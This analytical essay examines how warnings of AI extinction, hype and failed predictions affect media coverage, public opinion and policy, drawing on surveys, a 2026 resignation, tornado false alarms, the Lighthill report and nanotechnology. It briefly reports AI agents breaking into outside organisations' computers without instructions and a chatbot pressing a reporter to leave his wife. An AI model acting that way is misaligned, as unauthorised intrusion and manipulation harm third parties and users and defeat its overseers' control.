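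Nobody knows how much money and legislation AI's present harms would have attracted without the warnings of extinction, because ChatGPT drew attention to every AI problem at once. The record is evidence against the idea that extinction drew so much attention that other causes shrank. But the warnings could still distract regulators in a subtler way. The science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, quoted in Prospect, fears that regulators who plan for a "future fantasy" will "lose sight of where the real power lies". A government could fund research on biased software and still leave a few companies in control of the technology.

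### How the news selects dramatic predictions

Bareis is more convincing about how dramatic claims get into the news. In February 2023 the *New York Times* published a reporter's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Stories about an uncanny machine attracted readers whether they inspired hope or fear. The *Times* also wrote of an "arms race" between technology companies, although Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper he was sometimes concerned when people used the word "race". According to Bareis, journalists used the language of battle more than the chief executives did. If such language encourages companies to cut corners, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested, newspapers share the responsibility.

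A reporter can give a misleading picture of expert opinion even if every quotation is accurate. Suppose one researcher in ten expects AI to cause a catastrophe, and a reporter talks to 20 of them and quotes the most alarming. The chance that at least one of the 20 expects a catastrophe is

1 − 0.9^20,

or about 88%. Readers will meet the alarming view in nearly nine articles out of ten, though nine researchers out of ten reject it. A reporter who looked for the most hopeful quotation would mislead readers in the same way.

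In the newspaper articles from 2021–22, Vicsek and colleagues found more disappointment with AI than hype, and most articles contained neither. The hype was often only a sentence or two linked to someone from industry with a stake in the product. Coverage still varied greatly with the choice of sources. Among articles that quoted only people invested in the AI system under discussion, 71% mainly described benefits, compared with 12% of articles that quoted no such people.

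Bareis recommends ignoring people who spread hype, because even criticism gives them attention. To follow this advice, journalists must first decide which predictions are hype. Price's argument implies that wrongly dismissing a warning of extinction as hype could do very serious harm.

### Which warnings people say would make them act

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Unlike a rating scale, this method forces people to choose between messages.

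Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The paper's abstract says that existential risk messages did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results they came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test measured which messages people preferred, and those may not be the ones that persuade people to act. In focus groups, for example, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could shift its score. One about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality pulled down the mental-health score, which would otherwise have been about average. A better message about extinction might have raised that theme's score. Messages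 about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, so people don't dismiss every kind of catastrophe.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for a communications agency and the Centre for Future Generations. All of them work in advocacy or close to it, and their earlier survey had already suggested that jobs and relationships were the best themes. But they consider themselves part of the AI safety community and also want governments to prevent extinction, so they had little reason to hope that messages about extinction would fail. Their strategy reverses the distraction hypothesis. They hope that public anger over present harms will lead to independent audits, legal liability and safety tests before release, which would also help against catastrophes. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots.

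Google searches give some support to Trippenbach and colleagues' argument. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out but were never common, and the Bletchley summit hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had been talking to a chatbot. Searches are a rough measure of interest, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, and people can want regulation without looking it up.

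They offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond less to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They have not tested any of these explanations for AI. They discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which made Americans more concerned about nuclear war. They answer that many people at the time remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If so, warnings about AI should become more persuasive once people have seen an AI do serious damage.

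### A talk at Harvard

A longer presentation may persuade people whom a short message doesn't. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). They asked people to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them.

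Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because participants had to choose one of seven ranges and the middle answer moved up by one range.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Average change |
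|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have changed their answers most because the arguments were new to them, while people who knew the subject had already taken those arguments into account. But newcomers are also least able to spot a weak argument, which would also produce this pattern. The experts' average fell only because two of the ten changed their answers.

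The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate beforehand was already three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey. The researchers, however, were not asked to assume that nobody would intervene. Only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both surveys, and those whom Soares failed to convince may have left sooner. Soares was the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the study, so he had several reasons to want the talk to work. Kestin and Soares mention that the audience was self-selected and may have felt pressure to agree. The study had no control group or follow-up survey weeks later.

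Before the talk, 93% of participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. The study did not measure whether any of them intended to act on this view.

### Promises of abundance

Predictions of abundance have had limited success in persuading the public. In the five-country survey, only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, the optimists were mostly men and better-off people. This fits Cathy O'Neil's complaint that people who benefit from a system assume it must be good.

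The five headlines about AI's benefits in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments promise much less than an optimistic vision such as *Machines of Loving Grace*. The estimates in their article also concern the headlines about extinction. A more direct experiment would give some people a shortened version of Amodei's essay and others a text on another subject, then ask both groups about safety rules. If the essay made readers less willing to accept delays, it would hinder safety in a way Amodei didn't intend.

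The polls suggest that different promises about AI would have different effects on the public. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found some optimism that AI would lead to medical discoveries, but wide concern that it would take jobs. People who expected it to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. A world in which machines do most of the work is central to the visionaries' idea of abundance, but readers who depend on their wages may see it as a threat.

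### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the industry, left Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked on the early stages of training language models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported more than 125 million views. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, later counted 169 million, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received.

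Prospect points out that Bostrom had given the same warning in 2014, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, had left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers. Hinton was much better known than Coxon, so fame can't explain the difference.

Coxon did have some unusual credibility. He told Axios that he left Anthropic before receiving any of his shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the future. Other insiders then supported him. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei said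 he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

People already active in AI safety also spread the posts. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and members of the safety community for advice, and a network of researchers at nonprofits quickly amplified his posts. Some critics regard the episode as a coordinated plot to get rules that favour the biggest companies. But the network's help doesn't explain why this warning spread so much further than earlier ones, since many of the groups involved had been active for years and had every reason to amplify those too.

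The biggest change was in the news. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Readers who had dismissed AI escaping its makers' control as science fiction now had recent examples. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation for *The Day After*, though the break-ins did far less harm than the bombing of a city. The insiders' support probably helped too, but it came within days of the posts, so nobody can separate the two effects.

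A post can also reach far more people without a comparable rise in public concern. Suppose N people see it first, and each viewer leads on average to k new viewers, with k below 1. The total audience is

N/(1 − k).

If k, the average number of new viewers each viewer brings in, rises from 0.72 to 0.99, the audience becomes 28 times as large, even though k has risen by only about 38%. The increase in views is therefore much larger than the increase in people's worry since Leike's resignation. View counts also include repeat visits by the same person.

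Opinion in polls changed much less than attention did. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans said that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The pollsters had asked the same question since March, so this comparison is much better than one between different polls. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, random sampling alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The question was also about AI's current effects, so people might have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answers.

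Higher figures in other polls may not mean that this fear has grown, because the questions differed. In October 2025, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In mid-September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of it, in a Politico poll reported by The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). By the end of that month, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% throughout would not have called it likely, but might have called it a moderate risk and would have had good reason to be concerned.

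Support for rules also depends on the question asked. The Quinnipiac poll found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, while 48% of Politico's respondents wanted a pause. CBS News found that most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but it did not make them choose between speed and safety. Reuters/Ipsos did, and 73% cared more about safe development than about staying ahead of other countries. Politicians acting on these results would find safety standards much easier to defend than a pause.

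The leaders of AI companies reacted faster than the public, and Amodei called for pacing AI development only four days after Coxon's posts. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, so Congress had little chance to act quickly. Americans vote in the midterm elections on 3 November, but even a clear swing against politicians who favour fast AI development would be hard to interpret. The Straits Times reports that noise from data centres has angered their neighbours, so some voters may oppose these politicians because of the noise and others because they fear extinction.

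## What failed predictions do to later warnings

Thirteen months before Coxon resigned, after many users found OpenAI's new GPT-5 disappointing, two White House advisers concluded that people like him had been wrong to fear imminent AGI. Coxon still found an enormous audience, so a prediction that seems to fail doesn't always discredit later warnings. But exaggerated predictions have helped cause AI researchers to lose funding before, and in nanotechnology they left hardly anyone studying a possible danger.

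### When a warning is a false alarm

People tend to stop listening to someone who keeps warning them about things that don't happen. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy. The villagers had good reason to stop trusting the boy, because he was lying. But an honest expert who puts the chance of a disaster at 10% expects it not to happen nine times out of ten, so its absence doesn't show that she was wrong.

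It should still lower her listeners' trust a little. Imagine a town that thinks its expert is equally likely to be reliable, in which case disasters follow 10% of her warnings, or an alarmist, in which case they follow 1%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is reliable after n warnings and no disaster is

0.9^n / (0.9^n + 0.99^n).

The probability that the expert is reliable is 48% after one warning with no disaster and 28% after ten. If a disaster follows the eleventh, it rises to 79%. The town should therefore be slow to give up on her. People who remember only that "the expert said there would be a disaster" will give up much sooner.

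It can make sense to act even on warnings that are usually false. If C is how bad it is to take shelter, L is how bad it is to be caught outside, and p is the share of warnings that come true, sheltering is worthwhile when p · L > C. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites an estimate that 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. At that rate p is 25%, so sheltering is worthwhile if being caught outside is more than four times as bad as sheltering.

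Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in American tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed, and adjusted for other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio, a fairly ordinary gap between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They estimate that the fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. But forecasters who try to avoid false alarms also tend to miss more tornadoes, and Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading one kind of error for the other.

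In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons attributes the extra deaths to the cry-wolf effect. But he and Sutter did not observe anyone ignoring a warning, and other research casts some doubt on his explanation. Lim and colleagues found that residents' beliefs about the false-alarm ratio bore little relation to the actual ratio in their county. In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues called the earlier evidence incomplete and inconclusive. They studied missed tornadoes as well as false alarms, since a warning service can also lose trust when it fails to warn people.

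These percentages don't apply to AI. A single agency issues tornado warnings, and residents usually learn within an hour whether a warning was right. Warnings about superintelligence come from many people who disagree with one another, and some of those warnings will take decades to resolve. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, whereas slowing AI development could cost companies billions of dollars. The cry-wolf effect might be weaker for AI because few of the predicted dates have passed, or stronger because the public can hold one person's mistake against everyone with similar views.

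### Simon, Lighthill and the British cuts

Promises about what computers would achieve did more damage to early AI research than any other predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's American founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would value (Galanos, 2023, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*). In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

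In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked James Lighthill to review AI research. Lighthill was a mathematician known for his work on fluids. According to John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council wanted help deciding which AI research to support. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), Lighthill described his report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

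Lighthill reported "a pronounced feeling of disappointment" among people in AI and related fields, and blamed a problem called combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten options at each step has to consider 100 sequences for a two-step problem, but ten billion for a ten-step one. A method that works in a small demonstration can therefore be useless in the real world. He also mentioned letters in which respected scientists speculated that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He offered these as a reason for scepticism, so grand visions counted against the field.

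Britain then cut its support sharply. Edinburgh, an internationally known centre for AI, suffered most, and several leading researchers moved to the United States. Geoffrey Hinton had begun his doctorate at Edinburgh in the year the council commissioned the report. He later moved to the United States and then Canada, where he worked on the neural networks behind today's AI.

The failed promises of the 1950s gave the council a good argument for cuts that it may have wanted anyway. The dates don't quite fit the common account, in which the cuts were a punishment for broken promises, because Simon's 1965 forecast still had twelve years to run when Lighthill's report came out. The council also had other motives. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) notes that the council had given Lighthill a strong steer about what it expected him to find. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues that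 Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He approved of factory automation and of computer models in psychology, and objected mainly to research that aimed at general intelligence. Galanos adds that senior researchers at Edinburgh were feuding, and that the council knew about it.

Other countries reacted differently. According to Hirsch-Kreinsen's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), the criticism hardly affected AI research in West Germany. American researchers soon attracted funding for "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum warned Congress that Japan's new computing programme threatened America's lead. Galanos quotes historians who report that colleagues mocked him as "chicken little" while legislators treated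 him as a seer. So ten years after Lighthill, a scientist from a supposedly discredited field could alarm a government by pointing to a foreign rival.

The cuts probably did more lasting harm to discussion of AI's dangers than to AI itself. Anyone who warned about superintelligence first had to claim that machines could become very intelligent, the same claim that had embarrassed the field. Galanos describes how British and European researchers avoided the term "AI" after a second disappointment at the end of the 1980s. Scientists who would not use the term in a grant application were unlikely to speculate in public about how AI might cause a global catastrophe.

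### Nanotechnology without the assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of molecules that would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He wrote that they would bring material abundance, but warned that assemblers that escaped control and copied themselves without limit could turn the living world into "gray goo".

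Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil and read a draft of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He then published an essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Joy argued that self-replicating technologies, including nanotechnology and intelligent robots, could give individuals the power to cause mass destruction. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research.

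His essay appeared at an awkward time for the American government. President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative that January, and it began in 2001 with a budget of roughly $460 million a year. Its supporters also made bold promises. Hirsch-Kreinsen notes that promoters of a new technology must connect their promise to current research, or people will dismiss it as a pipe dream. Drexler had not built an assembler, so the programme's leaders had both a scientific and a political reason to keep their distance from him.

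Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel prize in chemistry, made the scientific argument against Drexler's assemblers. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he wrote that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control the atoms around a reaction, and that these fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. When they debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley said that cells depend on water and can't make materials such as steel. He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

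That line helps explain why assemblers became unwelcome, though it had nothing to do with whether they were possible. The nanotechnology act that President Bush signed the same week authorised $3.7 billion over four years. An earlier version had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but in the final act Congress asked instead about "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already used. Officials had turned away from Drexler's idea before anyone had shown it to be impossible. When the National Research Council carried out the study in 2006, it concluded that nobody could reliably predict what his kind of manufacturing would eventually achieve.

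Nanotechnology did get safety research, but on the possible toxicity of tiny particles rather than on self-replicating machines. Prince Charles's reported worries about gray goo attracted much attention in Britain in 2003, and that year the government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The academies saw no sign of self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They concentrated on nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into products, and recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals. In 2008 researchers at Edinburgh and elsewhere found that long carbon nanotubes placed in the abdomens of mice caused inflammation like that from asbestos. The American nanotechnology programme's spending on health and environmental research rose from about $35 million (3% of its budget) in 2005 to about $90 million (5%) in 2010.

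Toxicologists would probably have studied nanoparticles even if nobody had mentioned gray goo, since they already knew about asbestos and air pollution. The public alarm may have brought forward official inquiries such as the British one, but it also had a drawback. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, describes a worry among scholars that by studying the ethics of implausible technologies, they made those technologies seem more credible and neglected more urgent problems. People may also dismiss a technology too soon. Hardly anyone kept preparing for assemblers, even though Smalley had not proved his case against them.

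AI safety research could shift in the same way, from systems nobody has built to faults in current products. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much the two problems have in common. A study of nanotube toxicity does nothing to stop a self-replicating machine, but a method for detecting deception in today's models might also work on more capable ones.

### GPT-5 and the summer of 2026

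Altman had raised very high expectations for GPT-5, comparing it to a "PhD-level expert" in every subject and saying it had made him feel useless. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, it set records on standard tests. But technical faults and the abrupt withdrawal of older models annoyed users, and many thought it worse in everyday use. David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

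Garrison Lovely reported these reactions in MIT Technology Review and reproduced the article's opening in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. The advisers were blaming people who feared AGI for someone else's failed prediction. Altman had oversold GPT-5, while those people mostly expected AGI later. Even *AI 2027* did not predict superintelligence before 2027. But because promises and warnings both depend on AI becoming very powerful, a disappointing product can damage the credibility of its maker's harshest critics.

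GPT-5's disappointing reception was weak evidence against short AGI timelines. A policymaker might have thought AGI had a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. If a disappointing release in 2025 was 50% likely given AGI by 2030 and 80% likely otherwise, Bayes' rule lowers that estimate to 21%. These numbers are invented, but no plausible numbers would make a single release proof that AGI is further away.

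Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety and governance, and most said their timelines had lengthened slightly. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) describes a larger swing. He says forecasts of transformative AI shortened dramatically early in 2025, then became longer than before by the end of the year. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that even AGI within 30 years would justify having many people working on the problem.

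Russell and Toner are right that a danger can deserve attention long before it arrives. But predictions that it would arrive soon had helped attract that attention, and a campaigner can't easily use a date for publicity and then call it unimportant once it looks wrong. The people Lovely interviewed feared that Washington would overreact and weaken recent progress on AI rules. Marcus criticized short timelines in the same period, and for several months his case was the stronger one.

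In July 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure of similar breaches shifted the debate from when AGI would arrive to whether companies could control the systems they already had. By late September, the president whose advisers had dismissed imminent AGI was signing an accord on "Super Intelligence". Critics of the warnings also changed their approach. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Evan Hubinger's support for Coxon as either a public-relations blunder or marketing through fear, weeks before an Anthropic share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Both explanations concern why he spoke and don't address whether he was right.

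An accident can also work against bold predictions. In 2013 two Oxford economists, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation, and five years of dramatic forecasts followed. Audétat dates the end of that excitement to March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona and the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. The crash made AI look less capable than its promoters had claimed, whereas the Hugging Face break-in made it look harder to control and more capable than sceptics had claimed.

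The summer's events confirmed that AI agents can do serious damage that nobody asked for. They did not show that AGI was imminent or that it would kill everyone, and people who treat them as proof of either are repeating the mistake that Sacks and Krishnan made with GPT-5.

### Whether technological apocalypses have a life cycle

Ben Landau-Taylor argues in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) that fears of AI follow a pattern that began after the First World War. Intellectuals argue, usually soundly, that something would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme. Some then vividly describe how it could happen within a decade or two, with weaker arguments but careful caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story and drop the caveats. The public waits 20 or 30 years, loses interest without anyone admitting a mistake, and moves on to fearing another apocalypse.

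He argues convincingly that predictions lose their caveats. Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs were at risk, and this became the headline "47% of all jobs will be automated by 2034". Scholars can drop caveats too. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, describes *AI 2027* as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, but people keep control of the AI in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*.

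His figure of 20 to 30 years fits his own examples less well. Fear that another war would end civilisation lasted from 1918 to 1939 and ended because the war came. In his account, fear that fallout would make the whole Earth radioactive lasted a decade or two after 1950. Fear of nuclear winter began in the 1980s and faded largely because the Cold War ended. Fear of runaway global warming became widespread in the late 1980s and, he says, has lost force only in the last couple of years. These periods range from about 10 to more than 35 years, and he doesn't measure public concern for any of these fears.

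Even an unbroken record of failed predictions would tell us little about whether AI is dangerous. If six warnings of the end of civilisation each had a 10% chance of coming true, the chance that none of them did would be 0.9^6, or 53%. Six failures would therefore be more likely than not, even if every warning had deserved serious attention. Landau-Taylor accepts that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council in February 2026 goes further and suggests that talk of AI doom matters less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties, because it resembles older prophecies. But people can describe a real danger in the language of an old myth, so the resemblance is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

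### Disasters that people averted

Landau-Taylor's list also mixes disasters that were never going to happen with some that people may have prevented. He writes that industry proved perfectly able to solve pollution, but adds that most wealthy countries required it to by law in the 1970s. He also mentions that manufacturers replaced the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damaged the ozone layer.

The ozone case is the clearest example of a warning that worked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without those limits. By 2065 it had lost two-thirds of its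 ozone, and people in cities such as Washington would burn after about five minutes in the summer sun. Someone who knew only that no such loss had occurred might think Molina and Rowland's prediction was wrong.

It is harder to judge whether the warnings about the "Y2K bug" were wrong. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers warned that these programs would fail at the start of 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. The repairs fixed real faults and prevented some failures. But countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary.

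When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning doesn't always deserve credit. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. New varieties of wheat and rice helped prevent this, but plant breeders had begun developing them decades before his book.

Campaigners can abuse the claim that they averted a disaster. *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse* (Mascareño, 2024) argues that apocalyptic stories present a catastrophe as inevitable yet avoidable if people act now. Such a story can't be proved wrong, because if the catastrophe doesn't come, the person telling it can say either that people acted or that it is still on its way. To earn credit, campaigners need to show how the action removed the danger. Scientists could do this for CFCs, for example, by measuring their decline in the air and calculating what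 would have happened otherwise. AI has no such measurement yet, though a public record of dangerous behaviour that safeguards had blocked would be a start.

### Making warnings that survive a quiet year

Stating a probability helps people respond sensibly when a warning might be wrong. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change their decisions. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions. However, they saw the result after each decision, and people can't get that kind of practice with warnings about superintelligence.

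If people are still here in 2036, that will not disprove Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction, but many will remember only that someone at Anthropic said AI could kill everyone. He and others who give such figures could protect their credibility by also predicting what should happen sooner. In 2024, for example, someone worried about losing control of AI could have given a 70% chance that an AI agent would break into an outside organisation without instructions by the end of 2027. Readers could score that prediction by then.

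A warning should also state its conditions. "AI will probably cause a catastrophe by 2035 if governments impose no safety tests" becomes void rather than false if governments impose such tests. The condition has to be specific enough for an outsider to check, or it becomes the kind of excuse that Mascareño describes.

Forecasters also need to tell people when they change their minds. After critics took its title as a prediction for that year, *AI 2027* added a note at the top, which Landau-Taylor quotes. When theписers published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2032. The original text explained this in a footnote. The note was honest, but most people who hear of the scenario will see only its title. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms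 and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism after false alarms, and a range of dates on the cover would have been more transparent than a footnote.

A forecaster whose revisions nearly always go in the same direction is probably adjusting too slowly. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold next year. If she gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, she is consistent if she thinks next year's evidence is equally likely to move her to 20% or 40%. But if she expects to lower her estimate to 20% whatever happens, she should lower it now.

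A receding date isn't always a sign of this mistake. Hirsch-Kreinsen quotes a German AI scientist who complained in 1994 that his colleagues promised results in 10 years and, 10 years later, promised them in 20. But someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year can, without contradicting herself, move her date back by a year every year, because she will always think AGI is as likely as not to arrive within about seven years. If she has said the same for 20 years, though, readers should doubt the 10%, because if it were right, there would have been only a 12% chance of AGI not arriving in that time.
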